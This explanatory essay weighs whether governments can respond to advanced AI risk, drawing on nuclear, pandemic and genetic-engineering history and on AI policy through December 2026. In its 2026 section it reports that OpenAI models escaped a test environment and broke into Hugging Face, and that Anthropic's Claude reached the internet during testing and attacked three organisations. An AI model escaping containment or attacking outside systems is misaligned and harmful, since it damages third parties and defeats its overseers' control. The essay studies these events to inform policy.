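After the discovery of fission, Szilárd persuaded American, British and Danish physicists to withhold their results on chain reactions. Frédéric Joliot-Curie, in France, declined and published a paper on the neutrons that fission releases. According to MIRI, that paper caused several powers to start weapons programmes. The pause in recombinant DNA research was also voluntary, and it held. Secrecy is more fragile because a single publication ends it, whereas a pause can keep most of its benefit after one defection. Grace concluded that Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, though this may not have mattered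 much because the project fell far behind the American one for other reasons.

In 1939 Szilárd and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt that Germany might build atomic bombs, and suggested that America pursue them too. Roosevelt authorised a modest committee on uranium. Wellerstein doubted that the letter affected when the bomb arrived. In his account, the Americans had concluded by about 1941 that a bomb was probably too difficult to be worth the effort during the war. British scientists disagreed and sent a report explaining why, but the committee's chairman did not pass it on. A visitor from Britain then convinced Vannevar Bush, a senior administrator of wartime science, that the British scientists were right. Bush took control of the research and had moved it towards production by late 1942. Wellerstein acknowledged that his interpretations are stronger than most, though he did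 not expect serious historians to find them very controversial.

This history supports the argument for hope only in part. A warning from the most famous scientist alive did reach the president, but the government made its large effort three years later, after an official with the power to act came to believe that a bomb was feasible, and that effort was an attempt to build the weapon. During the war, Bush, Szilárd and the physicist Niels Bohr foresaw an arms race, and Bush lobbied for international control of the bomb. In September 1945 he warned President Truman that a secret race "can lead to a very unhappy world". The government responded much more effectively to the danger of losing a race than to the danger of the race itself, and a country that fears losing a race to AGI may do the same.

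Grace was investigating whether scientists can usefully prepare for a danger in advance. Governments appear in both of her studies mainly as institutions the scientists want to persuade or avoid, so neither study answers the question MIRI asked in 2013.

### COVID-19

Pandemics were also on MIRI's 2013 list, and in 2020 governments faced one. COVID-19 meets the fifth criterion unusually well because leaders could catch the disease themselves, and Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, was admitted to intensive care. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, but many governments in Europe and the Americas waited until March to impose strict measures. Governments did better with vaccines. Several paid for doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work, and regulators authorised the first ones before the end of the year. But rich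 countries secured most of the early supply, a failure of the global coordination that the third criterion describes.

The case fits AGI poorly on the second criterion, because governments had long experience of influenza and more recent experience of SARS. That makes their slow start more discouraging, since personal danger and a clear official warning did not lead them to act early even against a familiar kind of threat. The vaccines show that governments can move very fast once they are convinced, but that speed would help with AGI only if a late effort can still succeed.

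### Matching institutions to kinds of AI

More recent researchers have mostly used history to choose between policies. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), Michael Vermeer of RAND, a policy research organisation, compared AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose these four mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy how governments or scientists had managed them, but also wanted cases that differed from each other. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects how countries use it. Others wanted the kind of openness that shaped the Internet, or a pause like the one in genetic engineering before the Asilomar conference.

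This is a sensible way to test popular proposals, but it can't show how often governments fail. Vermeer also defined a failure of governance narrowly, as a bad outcome caused by a breach of existing controls. Much of what went wrong before 2008 would not count, because Blinder and others blamed gaps in the controls as well as breaches.

Nuclear proliferation, a case MIRI put off in 2013, has been more limited than many people expected. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. By Vermeer's count, only ten have ever acquired them, and South Africa dismantled its own. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Governments achieved this partly by monitoring things that inspectors can find, such as fissile material and weapons tests. But the main treaty against proliferation dates from 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima, and the risk of nuclear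 war remains. That delay is not very reassuring if AGI needs careful work in advance.

Vermeer presented encryption as a cautionary example. The US government treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Determined users abroad obtained it anyway, American software companies probably lost business, and the weakened versions made for export left security holes that people were still discovering in 2023. Controls had worked better earlier, when the National Security Agency sought agreement with academics about which research it could review. Vermeer attributed the later failure to the loss of that agreement and to the difficulty of controlling knowledge and software.

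He found a similar pattern in genetic engineering. The 1974 pause succeeded in a small community discussing a narrow technical question. The later debate about editing human embryos involved more people, more money and harder ethical disagreements, and in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first babies with edited genomes. Other researchers had known about his work and had not stopped him. Vermeer treated Asilomar as a success more readily than Grace had. He was right that scientists reached their immediate goals, but she had good reason to doubt that this is strong evidence of how they would handle a danger that turns out to be real.

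From these histories he drew conditional advice:

- If AI is very dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on physical equipment that inspectors can monitor, something like the institutions for nuclear technology may suit it.
- If AI poses little danger, governments can fund research and leave most of the rules to the private sector, as they did with the Internet.
- If AI is dangerous but cheap to develop, shared norms like those in genetic engineering may work better than aggressive controls like those on encryption.

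Vermeer did not think any of the four was a perfect analogue. He noted that the products of AI development are digital and that, in 2024, accounts of an AI catastrophe were much less concrete than accounts of nuclear war. He expected a pause to fail unless people first agreed on the risk, though he acknowledged that a frightening incident could change this.

Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University took one of these comparisons much further in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and reviewed 43 of them. Critics of the analogy object that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy, that private companies develop it, that it changes quickly, and that software is harder to monitor than uranium. They also argue that countries lack a shared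 sense of danger about AI like the one Hiroshima gave them about nuclear weapons.

Hatz accepted these differences but argued that the comparison can still be useful. It gives people concepts, such as deterrence, for describing how AI rivals might behave. People can also learn from it what to avoid. For example, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Nuclear history also makes ambitious proposals easier to take seriously, because between 1944 and 1951 powerful people considered giving up national control of the bomb.

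Hatz's defence is persuasive about how researchers should use analogies, but less useful for prediction. Deterrence can be a useful concept even if AI rivals do not deter each other, but a forecast that policymakers will succeed or fail requires the past case to resemble the new one in whatever caused the success or failure. Hatz also left out works that discuss the analogy without making recommendations, which probably excluded some sceptics. The 43 works are far from independent evidence, since they repeatedly draw on the same few decades. Two of the scholars she reviewed, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, warned about drawing lessons from a sample of one. Another, Toby Ord, pointed out that nobody can rerun history to see what a different decision would have done.

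### What this changes about the 2013 verdicts

Grace, Vermeer and Hatz did not re-examine the financial crisis, so Sinick's small reason for concern is unchanged. The record on proliferation gives some reason for optimism about global coordination, at least where the dangerous materials are scarce and inspectors can find them. The response to COVID-19 gives reason for pessimism about early action.

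Vermeer and many of the scholars Hatz reviewed asked which institutions suit which kind of AI, whereas MIRI had asked whether policymakers would cope. Their question is more useful to someone drafting a law or treaty. But even the best-designed inspectorate will not help if governments create it too late, so the answer to their question still depends on the answer to MIRI's.

Verifying an AI treaty also depends on facts about AI that can change. A dangerous system might need an enormous data centre when governments sign the treaty but only ordinary computers ten years later, and inspectors who count specialised chips would then miss it. Caleb Watney now leads US policy work at Coefficient Giving, where Muehlhauser previously ran the US AI policy portfolio. Watney argues in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* that the most useful step is to build institutions that can adapt to new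 information and keep their mistakes fixable. Such institutions would need officials who act on unwelcome warnings, unlike Summers and his colleagues, who did not act on Born's in the 1990s.

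## What governments had done about advanced AI by December 2026

In 2013, Muehlhauser sketched an argument for hope with three steps: AI gives visible signals before it becomes dangerous, policymakers respond to them, and the response is enough. By December 2026, each step could be compared with what had happened so far. Muehlhauser and Sinick set no standard for this comparison, so it involves judgements they might not share.

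### Did visible signals come?

Scientists and company heads began warning the public in earnest in 2023. That March, thousands of people, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, signed an open letter asking developers to pause work on the most powerful systems for six months. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and hundreds of researchers signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Another signatory, Geoffrey Hinton, won a Nobel prize the next year for his work on neural networks. Muehlhauser's sketch had suggested that leaders could find the best expert opinion by looking for Nobel prizes, which would have led them to Hinton.

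In the summer of 2026, two companies disclosed incidents that people could understand with little expertise. OpenAI's models had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, as Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

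More warnings followed in September, described in ABC News's *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). One Anthropic researcher resigned in protest at risks he considered reckless, and a senior safety researcher there estimated a 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown, and Sam Altman scaled back development at OpenAI. Both men briefed the United Nations Security Council on 23 September.

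Muehlhauser had put the chance of no visible signals at more than 10%, but visible signals have appeared. Sinick was right that concern would spread from scientists to people around political leaders. But the signals have not convinced every political leader. That same month, President Trump called the issue a "hoax", and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said the industry's fears of extinction were overstated.

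### Did policymakers act?

Many governments had acted on advanced AI by December 2026, at very different speeds. The table lists the main steps, starting with the first international summit on AI safety, which Britain held at Bletchley Park.

| Date | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Declared at Bletchley that the most capable AI could cause catastrophic harm |
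| May 2024 | 16 companies | Promised at a summit in Seoul to publish plans for managing severe risks |
| August 2024 | EU | Brought the AI Act into force, with duties for general-purpose models starting a year later |
| January 2025 | United States | Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI |
| February 2025 | United States and Britain | Declined to sign the statement of a third summit, in Paris |
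| September 2025 | California | Required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents |
| December 2025 | New York | Enacted a similar law, the RAISE Act |
| December 2025 | United States | Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws |
| August 2026 | EU | The European Commission gained power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models |
| November 2026 | United States and China | Agreed in Shenzhen to set minimum guardrails for AI |

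The EU has gone furthest. Its law requires companies that build the most capable models to assess and limit the dangers. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its annual sales. The maximum fine is about eleven days' sales, so a profitable company might fear losing access to the European market more than the fine.

The Commission's AI Office used its new powers within about ten weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's incidents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, as Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the first requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models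 run in environments they cannot break out of. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests so far and was assessing the replies.

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before most people had heard of chatbots like ChatGPT. Legislators added the rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. Enforcement began more than five years after the proposal and a few weeks after OpenAI disclosed the breach at Hugging Face. The EU was slightly late even though it started earlier than almost anyone, which fits the fourth of the 2013 criteria, about work done in advance.

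American federal policy has moved the other way. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, and since then the main legal duties on these developers have come from California and New York. The two states' laws emphasise disclosure. Companies must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but they don't need a regulator's approval to release a model.

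By September 2026 members of Congress were more willing to regulate AI, though McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, cautioned that it might not happen quickly. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes several bills with support from both parties, none of which had enough votes:

- Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed that large developers publish safety frameworks covering catastrophic risk. The bill would also override state laws on AI development for three years.
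- Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced AI for dangers that include loss of control.
- Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns.

The three-year override could make matters worse by removing stronger state rules if Congress passed a weak standard. When Obernolte and Trahan circulated a draft in June, a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

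The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) think this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, though they expect the patchwork of state laws to survive. Trump can still veto whatever Congress passes.

China has had binding rules since August 2023 for companies that offer generative AI to the public. The rules deal largely with content, and many companies have had to pass a security assessment. President Xi Jinping went further at a summit in Washington in September 2026, saying that AI's development must always stay under human control (ABC News), but rules about content do little to ensure that.

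The second step of the argument for hope therefore holds for the EU and some American states, but much less for the US federal government. This exception is serious because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies. The EU can influence them through access to its market, but the federal government has more direct control over what they do in the US.

### The parallels with 2008

Sinick attributed the financial crisis partly to risks that no agency was responsible for. The EU may have a similar gap, because the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Both of the summer's incidents happened during tests, and some lawyers argue that the exemption prevents the Commission from acting on them. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. The exemption also doesn't cover testing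 in real-world conditions, so a court might have to decide whether it still applies to a laboratory test once the model has attacked someone outside the laboratory.

Unlike Sinick's bystanders, the AI Office has taken responsibility, though its legal authority is in doubt. The United States is closer to his description. The three bills in Congress would each give the main work to a different department: Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security. Hawley said that the administration already does some testing informally, which he welcomed but wanted formalized. Informal testing may work well, but an administration can end it without asking Congress.

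Another similarity, which a LessWrong reader noted in 2013, is that people were making money before the crash, and investors now have a great deal to lose from a slowdown in AI. Klaassen and colleagues link a $2.5 trillion sell-off in technology shares after the midterms to the new Congress, though such a fall can have several causes. A government that firmly restricts AI risks reducing many voters' savings.

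The comparison is weaker for the companies. Before 2008, the warning Sinick singled out came from a regulator, Brooksley Born, while lenders kept lending. In 2026, some of the loudest warnings came from people whose companies would earn less if others heeded them. A sceptic can reply that talk of extinction also advertises a product's power, and that outsiders cannot easily check whether a company has slowed down. Amodei himself worried that a slowdown might let Chinese companies pull ahead. That pressure, which James Miller had described in 2013, makes any voluntary restraint fragile.

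Washington's neglect of tail risk is the closest match to 2008. Johnson argued that companies can slow down voluntarily, and that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China. In comparing a fairly likely loss with an unlikely catastrophe, he gave little weight to how bad the catastrophe would be. Sinick had criticized the leaders of 1962 for accepting a risk of about 1%, and the risk from AI is still that high if the Anthropic researcher's 10% estimate is ten times too high. Analysts disagree about the probability, and someone who thinks it is one in a million is not neglecting the risk by ignoring it. But Johnson called the fears "overstated", which could mean that the true figure is 5% or almost zero, and the right policy could be very different in those two cases.

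### Talks between the United States and China

AGI was expected to pose a difficult global coordination problem, and the two leading countries began to address it in September 2026. At their summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, gives the same account of both steps as the American side. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but some experts thought the working groups could stop problems from escalating.

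The dialogue could be more useful than the channel. ChinaTechNews reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. If both countries tested for the same dangers, each would have a better idea of what the other knew. But in September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

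The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails", in the words of BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent gave the example that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. This goes beyond the November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is hard to tell how far beyond, because in the interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of major operations, which are far fewer.

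Verification is also difficult. Inspectors can look for fissile material, but neither government can easily find out whether an officer on the other side considered a decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation. EconoTimes noted in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that public statements did not include who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. A channel can still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, as the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 was meant to do. They created that hotline after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them, whereas the United States and China agreed on a channel before a comparable crisis, which is somewhat encouraging.

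Neither step slows the race. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese users rent in data centres abroad. Bessent argued that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI in their competition makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together. The American government had much the same priorities in the 1940s.

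Broader agreements place few requirements on the companies developing the most advanced AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights body with members well beyond the EU, opened an AI convention for signature in September 2024. The convention does not cover national defence or most research on systems not yet in use. In 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI, which can inform governments but not bind them. None of these agreements limits how capable an AI system may be. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

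### Cyberattacks

Sinick had reached no conclusion about cyberwarfare. By November 2026, AsiaOne reported, Bessent was saying that people were already carrying out cyberattacks with the Chinese models he considered dangerous. His answer was for American laboratories to stay ahead. A lead may help defenders who have access to the better models, but an attacker does not need the best model to break into a poorly protected system. The summer's incidents also showed that leading American models can themselves break into systems.

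Governments can also make the targets harder to attack. In 2024 the EU passed a law requiring makers of digital products to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. The requirement was due to start in September 2026. Legislators could pass the law without agreeing on what AI would be able to do, because such reports also help against human attackers.

### Disagreement over how governments are doing

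People who think governments are failing argue mainly that the response is too weak for the danger. MIRI wants the major powers to halt frontier development, and by that standard every measure so far is inadequate. Others who want much less are also dissatisfied. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, called for strong federal standards with independent testing, and Trahan described her own bill as "just the start". The critics' case got stronger over the summer, because companies that had promised to manage severe risks failed to contain their own models during tests.

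Opponents of heavier regulation fear that America would lose its lead and that China would develop the same systems less carefully. Some also doubt that legislators know enough to write good rules. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator who rejected Trump's description of the issue as a hoax, wanted the industry to work out standards first and Congress to write some of them into law later. The scientists who met at Asilomar in 1975 did much the same, and it worked well for research that turned out to be safe. The argument about China is strongest against a moratorium that binds only American companies. It is much weaker against incident reports or outside tests, which take little time, and it doesn't apply to an agreement that would bind China too.

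In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and doubt that it will become a superintelligence beyond human control. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades, because people and organisations adapt slowly. They therefore think governments should focus on making society more resilient, and warn that restricting who may build powerful AI would concentrate power and make society more fragile.

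Cybersecurity is a good example for Narayanan and Kapoor, since secure software is useful whatever AI turns out to be able to do. The breakouts are harder to fit into their account, because slow adoption protects people only from systems that do no harm before they are adopted, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. Relying on resilience also assumes that society survives the first serious failure and can learn from it. If it does, Narayanan and Kapoor have the better policy. Otherwise, governments need to control what happens inside the laboratories, where the EU's authority is in dispute and no US federal law clearly assigns the job.
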